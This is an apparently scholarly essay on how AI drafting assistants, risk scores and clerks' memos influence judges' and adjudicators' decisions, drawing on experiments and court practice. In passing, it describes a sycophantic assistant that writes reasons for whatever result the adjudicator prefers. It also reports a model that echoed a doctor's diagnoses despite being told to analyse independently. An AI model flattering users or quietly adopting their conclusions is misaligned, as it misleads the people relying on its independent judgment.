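Two competing figures may not cancel out. In *Combined anchoring* (2021), 475 German law students read a criminal case with sentencing recommendations from both the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations affected the sentences, and the results best fitted the explanation that each one had influenced different students. So an adjudicator given drafts for 1,500 and 600 might anchor on either. Competing drafts would stop the tool from pulling every adjudicator the same way, but they could make awards depend more on who hears the case.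 The order of the recommendations made no difference, which suggests that courts need not worry much about which draft comes first.

### Scores that judges often override

A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on these scores and conclude that they have had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A pooled analysis of 22 studies found that somewhat fewer people were in custody after courts introduced such tools, but more than half of the studies had serious flaws.

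The most rigorous evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a defendant's first hearing, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the defendant from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation.

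Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the trial followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, but most of that agreement would have happened anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly four points either way. It seems to have changed fewer than one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it.

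We can't easily tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment helps get around this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and that among those given signature bonds, 100 are later arrested in the group without recommendations and 90 in the group with them. Because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have been arrested if everyone had received a signature bond. The judge must therefore have given cash bail to about ten more of these people in the group with recommendations. The same reasoning applies to people who would not have been arrested, so the researchers can compare the number of errors in the two groups without knowing the total in either.

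In the real data, the rate of wrong decisions did not change, but this does not prove that the judge filtered out bad advice. On its own, the tool did worse than the judge, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. If the judge followed it slightly more often, decisions could get a little worse, but by too little to detect in a trial of about 1,900 cases.

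Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in this literature. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the tool's influence shrank over time, whereas automation bias might be expected to make it grow. But the judges may have learned that the scores were not very good. In studies of six pretrial tools, a randomly chosen defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court had a higher score than one who did not about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An adjudicator whose drafting assistant is right far more often than these tools could instead learn to trust it and check it less each month.

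### Why both findings can be right

The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured different kinds of decisions. A slight influence can change the number of months a judge chooses, but may not change her choice between cash bail and release. Suppose she requires cash bail when she thinks the risk is above 50%, and a recommendation raises her estimate by five percentage points. Her decision changes only if her original estimate was between 45% and 50%. The main Dane County analysis also treats all cash bail amounts alike, so it could not detect whether a recommendation led a judge to set a higher amount.

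In the deposit case, then, a figure in the draft is more likely to affect how much the adjudicator deducts for ordinary wear than whether she finds that the tenant burned the worktop.

A draft also contains reasons, and psychologists' two leading explanations of anchoring imply different effects for those reasons. If Mussweiler and Strack are right that a figure anchors people by bringing to mind facts that fit it, a draft that quotes the apology but leaves out how vague it was could anchor the adjudicator without mentioning 900. It would supply the one-sided facts she would otherwise have to recall herself.

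The other explanation is that an anchor distorts how people use a scale. In an experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave a lower weight in pounds for a giraffe. Estimating the raccoon's weight first did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height or of how many grand pianos would balance it. They seem to have pictured the same giraffe but put a different number on its weight. If this explanation is right, an assistant could avoid most anchoring by leaving the amount blank, although its arguments might still persuade the judge. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither explanation.

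Reasons could also make bad advice easier to reject. A judge can spot a misread invoice in a draft, but a risk score of five out of six comes with no reasoning for her to refute. The students in the Los Angeles default-judgment experiment caught most of the tool's mistakes when they had quotations to check.

Effort probably matters too. A judge who disagrees with a bail recommendation can make the other choice just as quickly. An adjudicator who disagrees with a finished draft has to replace its reasoning, amend the order and check that the rest still fits. If she would have allowed 400 for the carpet and the draft allows 500, she may decide that the difference isn't worth an hour's work. A drafting assistant could therefore change the outcome of many small disagreements that a risk score would not affect. The bail research cannot measure this effect, because the judges had no text to rewrite.

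Judges may also follow advice mainly when it suits them, a pattern that researchers call selective adherence. In the Virginia study, how judges departed from the tool depended on the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Some of these factors may be legitimate grounds for leniency, but Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the tool. In another study, of 62 bail judges, some improved on the algorithm by overriding it, apparently because they picked better information from the rest of the file. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though such addresses predicted little.

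An average can hide this pattern. Suppose two adjudicators each hear 100 similar deposit claims. Without drafts, one finds for the tenant in 60 and the other in 40. Each then receives drafts, half of them for tenants, and more readily adopts those that fit her own leaning. They might end up at 70 and 30. The average would still be 50, so a study that compared only averages would show no effect, even though a tenant's chances would depend far more on which adjudicator heard the claim.

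Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload affects how people respond to decision aids, but the Dane County trial varied only whether the judge saw the recommendation, not how much time she had. A judge who has an hour for a file can form her own view and compare it with the draft, but if she has only four minutes, the draft may be the only complete analysis she reads.

### An experiment with full drafts

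None of the studies above gave judges complete drafts that reached opposite results. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan randomised access to the tool, and the Los Angeles experiment randomised access to a tool's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review, so their finding of modest effects is weak evidence of how far judges would follow a ten-page draft ruling that is ready to sign.

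A direct test would use closed files on which experienced adjudicators disagree. For each file, the researchers would prepare one draft for the claimant and one for the respondent, and have outside lawyers confirm that the two were equally good. Each participating adjudicator would receive one of the drafts at random, or no draft, and would then write and sign a decision. For awards of money, the pull of the draft would be:

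pull = (average award after the high draft − average award after the low draft) / (high draft's figure − low draft's figure)

A pull of 0 means that the draft's figure had no influence, and a pull of 1 means that awards moved by the full difference between the drafts. The pull was about 0.36 for the judges who heard the student's sentencing demand and 0.47 for the car experts who priced the old Opel without giving objections. For yes-or-no questions, the pull would be how much more often the claimant wins after a draft in her favour than after one against her.

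The number of decisions needed depends on how small an effect the court cares about. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in how often claimants win, the researchers would need about 100 decisions for each version of the draft. To detect a difference as small as the 5.6 points in Dane County, they would need about 1,250. They would need more if each adjudicator decided several files, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

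Further variations would test the explanations above. Some adjudicators would get a figure without reasons, and others would get reasons with a blank for the figure. The time allowed would also vary, from ten minutes to an hour. To measure how much the effort of rewriting influences adjudicators, researchers could give half of them a button that instantly replaces the draft with an equally good one for the other side. They could estimate each adjudicator's leaning from her past decisions, because asking for her view of the file beforehand would make her decide before seeing the draft.

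Contested files can show how strongly a draft influences adjudicators, but not whether it makes their decisions worse. To test that, the experiment would also need files with a clear right answer, some with correct drafts and some with wrong ones. The adjudicators who worked without a draft would show how often people get those files right unaided.

Courts could not ethically run this experiment on live cases, since some litigants would receive drafts that the researchers knew to be wrong. But the Los Angeles court has said it tests its drafting tool on motions it has already decided, and the experiment could use such motions, with judges who had never seen them, without risk to anyone. The judges would know that their answers would not affect any case, which might make them less careful than usual, or more careful because researchers were watching.

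The button might be the most useful part. If the pull nearly vanished when adjudicators could get the opposite draft at once, much of it came from the work of rewriting, and a court could easily remove that part. If the pull stayed the same, the adjudicators would have been anchored or persuaded, and making it easier to disagree would not help them.

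## Which form of help leads to better decisions

An adjudicator who relies heavily on the assistant's answer makes better decisions when that answer is right and worse ones when it is wrong. To compare the forms of help, we need to know how often each one corrects her and how often it misleads her.

### Counting gains and losses

For cases that have a right answer, her accuracy with help, T, is roughly

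T = h + q1·f1 − q2·f2

- h is her accuracy without help.
- q1 is the share of cases in which only the assistant is right, and f1 is how often it then corrects her.
- q2 is the share in which only she is right, and f2 is how often it then misleads her.

In a hypothetical example, an adjudicator working alone is right 80% of the time. A recommendation corrects her in 75% of the cases where it could and misleads her in 40% of the cases where it could. Counterarguments are easier to dismiss, so their corresponding rates are 55% and 20%.

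| Assistant | Recommending | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (q1 = 0.12, q2 = 0.05) | 0.80 + 0.090 − 0.020 = 0.870 | 0.80 + 0.066 − 0.010 = 0.856 |
| Weak (q1 = 0.08, q2 = 0.12) | 0.80 + 0.060 − 0.048 = 0.812 | 0.80 + 0.044 − 0.024 = 0.820 |

The assistant's own accuracy is h + q1 − q2, which is 87% for the strong assistant and 76% for the weak one. With these values of f1 and f2, recommending leads to better decisions whenever the assistant is more accurate than the adjudicator.

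The formula assumes that help changes nothing when the adjudicator and the assistant already agree. That is unrealistic for an assistant that objects to every view she states. She and the strong assistant are both right in 75% of cases. If routine objections made her abandon one in 20 of those correct answers, her accuracy with counterarguments would fall from 85.6% to about 82%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people then adopted its answer 34% of the time. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people then adopted its answer 20% of the time. Together, these figures imply a gain in accuracy of about 4.5 percentage points. People missed out on about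 14 points by rejecting good advice and lost fewer than three by accepting bad advice, so under-reliance reduced accuracy much more than over-reliance did. But they could reject the advice with a click, whereas an adjudicator may have to rewrite a draft.

People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together scored lower, on average, than the better of the two working alone. But when people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

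### Three roles for the same assistant

The closest test of the comparison in the table is a small early study of news classification. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this correctly about 80% of the time alone. Some worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time and others with one that was right 65% of the time, and they knew which they had. After giving a first answer, each person saw one of three kinds of help:

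- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two likeliest, without choosing between them.
- The devil's advocate highlighted words that counted against the person's answer, even when the AI agreed with it, and pointed to an alternative.

With the 90% AI, people were clearly more accurate using the recommender than either of the other two. With the 65% AI, they were most accurate using the analyser, but its lead over the recommender could be due to chance. The study therefore supports giving recommendations when the assistant is stronger than the person, but provides less evidence for withholding them when it is weaker.

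With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate did clearly worse than the analyser. Ma and colleagues suspect that it made people doubt correct answers that they and the AI had both reached, which is the loss that the formula leaves out. People were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the AI was.

Each of the six groups had only a little over 20 people, and a highlighted word is very different from a legal argument. Everyone answered before seeing any help, so the study also didn't test what happens when a recommendation comes first.

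In a newer and larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared arguments for both sides with arguments for one, in five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. In one experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 over which of two statements was true. Accuracy stayed at about 50% in another, where people questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser.

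However, Carro and colleagues assigned the single advocate to each side in turn, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. An honest recommender argues for the answer it thinks is right. The advocate is more like a sycophantic assistant that will write reasons for whatever result the adjudicator prefers. The study suggests that people learn little from reasons produced that way.

### Doctors with two minutes to decide

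Experts under time pressure are a closer match for adjudicators in a busy court. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other medical staff 12 simulated cases of injured children and asked whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants listened to a report lasting about a minute and a half, then had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

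In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display organised the patient's information as it came in. In the rest, the same display also gave recommendations at the end. One recommendation in four was wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
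| Information and recommendation, against information only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Only the second interval excludes 1, so information with a recommendation led to better decisions than no help. The study did not establish that adding the recommendation to the information improved decisions.

Another reason for caution is that many people settled on a final answer before any recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases where a recommendation would follow and 55% of the time in cases with information only, although the displays had been the same up to that point. Part of the gap may arise because wrong answers that people later corrected were not counted as early answers, and part may be luck.

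These experts rarely changed their answers once they had decided. When a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, they switched to it in 15 of 66 instances, and when a wrong recommendation followed a right answer, they gave up the right answer in two of 31. That puts f1 at about 0.23 and f2 at about 0.06, far below the invented values in the table. If adjudicators are as firm, a recommendation shown after they decide will do little harm or good.

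### Before or after a first answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 70 American doctors. One group saw an AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

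This counts against having people decide before they see the AI's answer, at least where the AI is strong. The AI alone scored about as well as doctors who used it, so doctors who anchored on its answer were usually anchoring on a good one. The formula also predicts this, because a higher f2 does little harm when q2 is small.

The trial also exposed a fault in the AI-second version. The model received the doctor's answers along with an instruction to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. Instructing the model to ignore the adjudicator's result is therefore not enough, which is a reason to use a separate run that never receives it.

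Berger and colleagues take independence further: a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer breaks any tie. In simulations using existing answers, this method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because people and AI often make the same mistakes. The method still did better because the AI was right 77% of the time.

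In the deposit case, if the adjudicator and the assistant disagreed about the carpet claim, a colleague would decide it afresh. This would have happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is a lot of extra work for a court that adopted AI because it was short of staff. If the tenant had given evidence at a hearing, the colleague would also have to decide without having heard her.

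An AI can also offer help throughout the work. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes a flight-simulator study in which 32 professional pilots had to choose an airport for an emergency landing. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover best because it did not account for heavy traffic there. Pilots who received only a recommendation chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots with no AI. Pilots who received hints about nearby airports throughout the flight were better at avoiding Hanover, even if they also got the recommendation at the end, but they still chose it more often than pilots with no AI.

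Pilots decided no faster with the recommendation alone than with the hints, because they had to stop and review the recommendation. But in another scenario, pilots who had followed the hints decided faster when a recommendation confirmed the plan they had already made. Zhang concludes that recommendations should come towards the end. For an adjudicator, that would mean working through the organised file issue by issue before seeing a draft.

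That recommendation is harder to follow when an adjudicator has four minutes per file. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, with similar accuracy, when they received advice before giving a first answer rather than after.

### Letting the assistant's confidence decide

The best form of help seems to depend on how good the assistant is, so Ma and colleagues suggest switching between forms according to the assistant's confidence in each case. The assistant would recommend one outcome when it is confident and set out the evidence for each outcome when it is unsure. Their experiment did not test this, because each person had the same form of help throughout.

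Switching works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Suppose an adjudicator is right 80% of the time, so the court sets the assistant to make a recommendation whenever its confidence is above 80%. If the assistant reports 90% confidence in 100 files but is right in only 70, it will make recommendations in all 100, even though she would have been right in about 80 of them alone. Zhang warns that calibration is very hard to achieve, since AI is often wrong with high confidence.

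A court could compare the assistant's answers with audited files to check its calibration on questions such as the date of a last payment, but not on questions such as what the tenant meant by "the mess in the living room".

Even well-calibrated confidence shows only how likely the assistant is to be right, while the formula also depends on whether the adjudicator would have gone wrong without a recommendation. Files that are easy for the assistant are often easy for the adjudicator too. If both would get nearly all the files right when the assistant is confident, recommending a decision in those files saves time but hardly improves accuracy.

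The difficulty of a question may be a safer guide than a confidence score to which form of help the AI should give. In an online experiment with 200 people, Zhang and colleagues treated a decision as hard when participants disagreed about it. People relied on the AI less appropriately in hard decisions, and explanations reduced over-reliance only in easy ones. A court could have several adjudicators answer the same questions on old files and see which ones they disagree on. It could then allow the AI to make recommendations on sums and dates, and require it to present both sides of the argument where meaning is disputed.

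Asking the adjudicator how confident she is could also help a court choose which files to review. In the debate experiments, people's answers were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, but that means about a quarter of the confident answers were still wrong.

### When accuracy is not enough

Two adjudicators can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose 100 landlords claim for stained carpets, and the tenant caused the stain in 50 cases. One adjudicator finds against 40 of the tenants who did it and five who did not. The other finds against 45 who did it and ten who did not. Both are right 85 times, but the second makes twice as many tenants pay for damage they did not cause. The first adjudicator's record is preferable because the law puts the burden of proof on the landlord.

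Signal detection theory measures this difference with a number called the criterion:

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The first adjudicator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so c is about 0.22. The second has rates of 90% and 20%, so c is about −0.22. A lower c means an adjudicator needs less evidence before she blames the tenant.

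*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this measure to compare five conditions. The study asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the conditions, but all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people with no AI, including a group that could also explore other interpretations. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation needed roughly as much evidence as people with no AI, though they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

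Benk and Miller regard the lower standard for saying yes as a hidden bias, and found that knowing more about the task did not protect people from it. But people without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations made them less cautious without making them rash. Miller also proposed evaluative AI, the approach that performs best here. Still, a court that measured only accuracy would miss such a shift, which could amount to a change in the burden of proof.

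An adjudicator can also decide correctly on the evidence and still be wrong about the facts. If the missing inventory turned up a year later and showed a spotless carpet, an order to repay the full deposit would still have been right on the evidence she had. Zhang relays a similar objection that reliance shouldn't be scored by results, because following a usually reliable AI can be sensible even in a case where it fails.

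Some questions have no single correct answer for the formula to calculate. If any deduction from 300 to 500 would be lawful for the carpet after ordinary wear, 350 is no more accurate than 450. A surgeon in the study by Mastrianni and colleagues objected to the AI's recommendations partly for this reason: "Many of these decisions are based on values and not data."

A court can still check whether an award falls within the lawful range, whether the reasons support it, and how much awards in similar cases vary between adjudicators. Less variation is not always better. An assistant that recommended 450 every time could make awards almost uniform, but its developer would be exercising a discretion that the law gives to the adjudicator.

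### A trial that would settle it

None of these experiments compared all four behaviours using real adjudicators. A trial could randomly assign adjudicators to five groups and give every group the same organised file, with the same summaries and citations, so that any difference between groups comes from the help with the outcome. One group would receive no such help. Each of the other four would receive a different kind: one recommended outcome, competing drafts, a counterargument to the view they state, or a recommendation after they have recorded a result. Only the last two groups should record an answer before receiving help with the outcome.

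Comparing overall accuracy alone would take far too many decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 87.0% and 85.6% in the first table, researchers would need about 9,500 decisions for each form of help. To detect the weak assistant's smaller difference, between 81.2% and 82.0%, they would need about 37,000 for each.

Measuring f1 and f2 separately takes much less work. To measure f2, researchers could choose files that unaided adjudicators nearly always get right and plant an error in the assistant's help. If recommendations mislead people 40% of the time and counterarguments 20%, about 80 decisions for each form of help would be enough to detect the difference. To measure f1, they could pair correct help with files that adjudicators nearly always get wrong, though these are harder to find. The court could then estimate q1 and q2 from a random sample of its own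 audited files and put all four numbers into the formula. Researchers would have to scatter the planted errors among many ordinary files, or the adjudicators would become more suspicious than they are at work.

The trial should also last for months. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 people guessed professions from short biographies with an AI's help. They over-relied on it more as they worked through 50 biographies, even when they did them in ten short sessions with breaks. Each group should face the same time limits. Otherwise, a slower form of help might lead to better decisions only because people spent longer on the case.

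Discretionary files need human graders. In the doctors' trial, the cases had no fixed answer key apart from the final diagnosis, so specialists graded the responses without knowing which group had produced them, and discussed any scores that were far apart (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier report of the trial). Experienced judges could grade decisions on wear and tear in the same way, by asking whether the award was lawful and whether the reasons dealt with the losing side's best point.

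## What the drafting work of clerks and registries shows

Judges have worked from other people's drafts for decades. Holvast and Mascini (2020), in *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?*, cite surveys in which 97.4% of US federal trial judges and 94.9% of federal appeals judges delegated the drafting of opinions. Courts that allow this can hardly object to an AI draft merely because the judge did not write it.

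But courts allow it on very different terms. In the table below, a bench memo is a clerk's written analysis of a case for the judge, and a registry is a court's permanent legal staff.

| Court | Who writes | When | Who directs the writer | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US appeals courts | A judge's law clerk | Bench memo before the hearing, draft opinion after it | The judge | Not the memo |
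| US Supreme Court, when choosing cases | One clerk on behalf of several justices | Before the justices vote | The clerk's own justice, often lightly | No |
| European Court of Human Rights, simplest cases | A registry lawyer | Before a single judge rules | The Court's President | No |
| Dutch district courts | An assistant employed by the court | Memo before the hearing, draft judgment after the judges confer | The judges hearing the case | Not the memo |
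| Court of Justice of the European Union | An Advocate General | Usually after the hearing, before the judges confer | Nobody | Yes |

### Memos with and without an answer

In *Clerking for an Appellate Judge*, Wasby (2008) used case files and a survey of clerks to study the chambers of Alfred Goodwin, a judge on the federal appeals court for the western states. Three judges hear each appeal there, and one clerk usually writes a bench memo for all of them. She reads the briefs, does some research of her own, and states the issues and her conclusions. Her judge rarely tells her what result to recommend, because she starts work before he has studied the case. He usually sends her memo to the other two judges without reading it.

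Some clerks recommended one result, but others gave the judges alternatives. In one appeal, a clerk set out three ways to rule. In another, an officer had given doubtful evidence that he smelled marijuana. The clerk advised the judges to uphold the convictions if the police could have justified a search without that evidence, and to send the case back if not. A clerk who writes a memo like this identifies the question that decides the case and leaves it to the judge. A drafting assistant could do the same in the deposit case by writing that the landlord may keep something for the carpet if the tenant's apology referred to the stain, and nothing if it did not.

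*Advice from the Bench (Memo)* (Johnson, Stras and Black, 2014) describes how Supreme Court justices have wanted different things from their clerks. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sandra Day O'Connor asked for memos with a recommended result. John Paul Stevens asked for no memos, but had his clerks read the file and discuss the case with him. Louis Brandeis, who joined the Court in 1916, refused any memo before the hearing. A former clerk recalled that Brandeis felt he owed the lawyers a mind "unscratched by the scribblings of clerks". *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) reports that Antonin Scalia often hired liberal "counter-clerks", perhaps because he valued hearing from people who disagreed with him. Between them, these justices used clerks in most of the ways people now propose to use AI.

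### Staff who belong to the court

American clerks work for a particular judge, but many European courts employ permanent staff who help whichever judge has the case. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has a registry of about 640 people, including lawyers and translators. Its lawyers have been drafting for so long that a chapter in *Legitimacy of Unseen Actors in International Adjudication* mentions a few staff members who began their careers writing draft judgments in longhand.

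A single Strasbourg judge can reject a complaint that plainly fails the Court's admissibility requirements, and a registry lawyer called a rapporteur prepares the case for that judge. Under Article 24 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as Lewik reproduces it, rapporteurs work under the authority of the Court's President, so the rapporteur does not report to the judge who signs the rejection. Strasbourg Observers (2020) complained that these rejections contain little or no reasoning. Someone whose complaint is rejected this way cannot tell whether the judge examined it or just approved the rapporteur's work.

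Dutch judicial assistants are involved in even more of the work. For *The Power of the Judicial Assistant/Law Clerk* (2016), Holvast spent eight months in two Dutch district courts, watched 27 hearings and interviewed 68 judges and assistants. Court managers, rather than judges, do most of the hiring. Some assistants stay for decades and know the court's routines better than most of its judges do. The same assistant usually handles a case from beginning to end, writing a memo, recording the hearing, joining the judges when they confer, and then drafting the judgment.

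A Dutch judge normally decides before reading the assistant's draft, because it comes after the judges have conferred, but the assistant has often given an opinion by then. Holvast and Mascini surveyed 80 Dutch judges and found that they rarely adopted a whole draft unchanged, but that assistants advised on the result in most cases. About 61% of the judges said the assistant had contributed considerably or very considerably to the outcome of a recent case, and only one said the assistant had contributed nothing. A rule that an AI system may draft only after the judge has decided would therefore achieve little if the same system had already suggested a result in its summary.

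Some courts let the parties see the advice their judges receive. The member states of the European Union appoint 11 Advocates General to its Court of Justice, who are as independent as the judges. One of them publishes a reasoned opinion on how the Court should decide a case, mainly when the case raises a new point of law. The judges need not follow the opinion, and one of the judges drafts the judgment. The parties have no right to answer the opinion, but they can compare it with the judgment and see where the judges disagreed with it.

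English magistrates, who are mostly volunteers without legal training, rely on a legal adviser. Holvast reports that the adviser should give legal advice in open court and repeat there anything said in private. The adviser must not take part in deciding facts or choosing the sentence, though research from the 1980s found that some advisers overstepped these limits.

A court could similarly publish an AI assistant's recommendation, or at least show it to the parties before the ruling. The losing side could then point out an error in it and see how closely the judge had followed it. However, an Advocate General signs her opinion and holds public office, while nobody has to defend an AI recommendation as their own.

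### Why 98% agreement proves little

Researchers have studied clerks' influence most closely at the US Supreme Court, which receives thousands of requests a year to hear a case and accepts about 1% of them. Most justices share the reading through the cert pool, in which eight of the nine took part in 2015. A randomly chosen clerk writes a memo that summarises each request and recommends whether to accept it (Blake, Hacker and Hopwood, 2015, *Seasonal Affective Disorder*). Every justice in the pool receives the same memo, and each justice's own clerks can comment on it.

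David Stras, then a law professor, compared the recommendations with the Court's decisions over four terms in the 1980s and 1990s. Johnson and colleagues, who include Stras, report that the two matched more than 98% of the time.

Two people could agree almost this often without reading any of the requests, so the agreement rate alone is weak evidence of the clerks' influence. Suppose a clerk recommends accepting 1% of requests at random, and the justices separately accept 1% at random. Both will reject 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the requests and both will accept 0.01%, so they will agree 98.02% of the time. The Court accepted a larger share of cases in the 1980s, so chance agreement would have been somewhat lower then, but still very high.

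When the clerk recommended accepting a case, agreement fell to just under 70%. That figure is more informative, because a random recommendation would almost never match an acceptance. It still doesn't prove influence, since clerks and justices may react to the same facts. Stras wrote in SCOTUSblog's *The Supreme Court's Gatekeepers* that the memos emphasise objective criteria, such as a disagreement between lower courts, which the justices would also look for. Clerks may also recommend what they expect the justices to want. ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In* quotes Stras as saying that the Court accepted more cases than the clerks recommended, so the justices did not always wait for a clerk's approval.

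To separate influence from agreement, researchers have to estimate what the justice would have done without the advice. Black and Boyd (2012) did this for more than 2,000 votes on 305 requests in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*. After accounting for each justice's likely vote, they found that the recommendation still mattered. Justices were more likely to follow a recommendation to accept a case if it came from their own clerk or from the clerk of a justice with similar politics. Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014) later found in *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* that justices followed recommendations more often when other information in the memo supported them.

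Justices therefore seem to check a recommendation against the rest of the memo and to discount it if they distrust its source. Both habits would help a judge who uses AI. But the clerk who makes the recommendation also selects the information around it, so a memo can be consistent and still misleading. And while a justice knows whose clerk wrote the memo, a judge may have little idea which way an AI system leans.

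Some of the clearest evidence that clerks influence which cases the Court accepts comes from Blake and colleagues, who used memos from 1987 to 1993 to compare summer requests for review with similar ones from later in the year. New clerks start in July with a few days' training and soon have to handle the summer requests. Recommending rejection is safer for them, because a justice may remember a bad case that a clerk urged the Court to take. New clerks were 36% less likely to recommend accepting a case, and summer requests were 16% less likely to succeed.

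The month a request arrives is unrelated to its merits, so clerks and justices were probably not just responding to the same good cases. But fatigue could explain part of the result. In recent years the justices have disposed of about 1,850 requests at their first meeting after the summer, and they might reject more of them regardless of what the clerks advised.

### When clerks do change decisions

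Clerks could affect how justices vote in the cases they do hear, but justices often hire clerks who share their politics, so the two would tend to agree anyway. Bonica and colleagues addressed this by using the gap between hiring and starting work, which is usually a year or two. If a justice's new clerks are more conservative than the last group, the difference should reflect the justice's views at the time of hiring, or chance, rather than any later change in the justice. The researchers could then test whether the justice's votes shifted in the same direction as the clerks' politics.

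The study measured the clerks' politics from their political donations, which more than 70% of the clerks had made. On average, a justice cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in a term with the most liberal ones. The difference was larger in closely divided cases (12%), high-profile cases (17%) and legally significant cases (22%).

Clerks had the most influence in important cases, so Bonica and colleagues think clerks mainly persuade their justices. If clerks mainly slipped their preferences into work that a busy justice did not check, they should have had the most influence in less important cases. Making judges pay closer attention to an AI draft might therefore not remove its influence, because a judge who studies the draft carefully also considers its arguments seriously. This is fine if the arguments are sound, but the study could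 not tell whether the changed votes were better or worse.

In lower courts, most of the figures come from judges' own estimates. Holvast and Mascini cite a survey in which 81 state high court judges estimated, on average, that a clerk had changed their view of the outcome in about 10% of cases. Judges may not notice every influence, and may not want to admit some they do notice.

Clerks can also affect a case through the questions a judge asks. Harry Blackmun, a Supreme Court justice until 1994, kept memos in which his clerks proposed questions for the hearing. Johnson and colleagues checked 40 of these memos against transcripts and found that Blackmun had asked 94 of the 230 proposed questions, or 41%. In the 1974 case over President Nixon's White House tapes, he asked three of 11. He might have thought of some of the clerks' questions himself, but they often wrote the memos long before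 he prepared for the hearing, in one case nearly three months before it took place. An AI assistant could likewise affect what evidence the adjudicator hears, without recommending any result, if it suggests asking the tenant what "the mess" meant but not who last had the inventory.

Holvast and Mascini came close to running the missing experiment, in which judges receive opposing drafts. They gave Dutch judges an invented case about a mother of three whom a mayor had ordered out of her home because of drugs found there. All the judges read the same description of the case. Some also read an assistant's memo emphasising points in the family's favour, and others read one emphasising points in the mayor's favour. The judges then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to suspend the eviction.

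| What the judges read | Average likelihood of suspending the eviction |
|---|---|
| Memo favouring the family | 7.0 |
| No memo | 5.3 |
| Memo favouring the mayor | 5.0 |

The memo for the family clearly changed the judges' answers, while the small effect of the other memo could be due to chance. This analysis included only 63 judges, and they knew the survey was about assistants, which may have made them more guarded than usual. They also gave a likelihood rather than a ruling.

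Still, the researchers had deliberately left explicit recommendations out of the memos. The change in emphasis alone had an effect, so an AI assistant that only summarises the file could have a similar one. Holvast found that some Dutch judges occasionally read the file before the memo to avoid bias, but most started with the memo and used it as a guide to the file.

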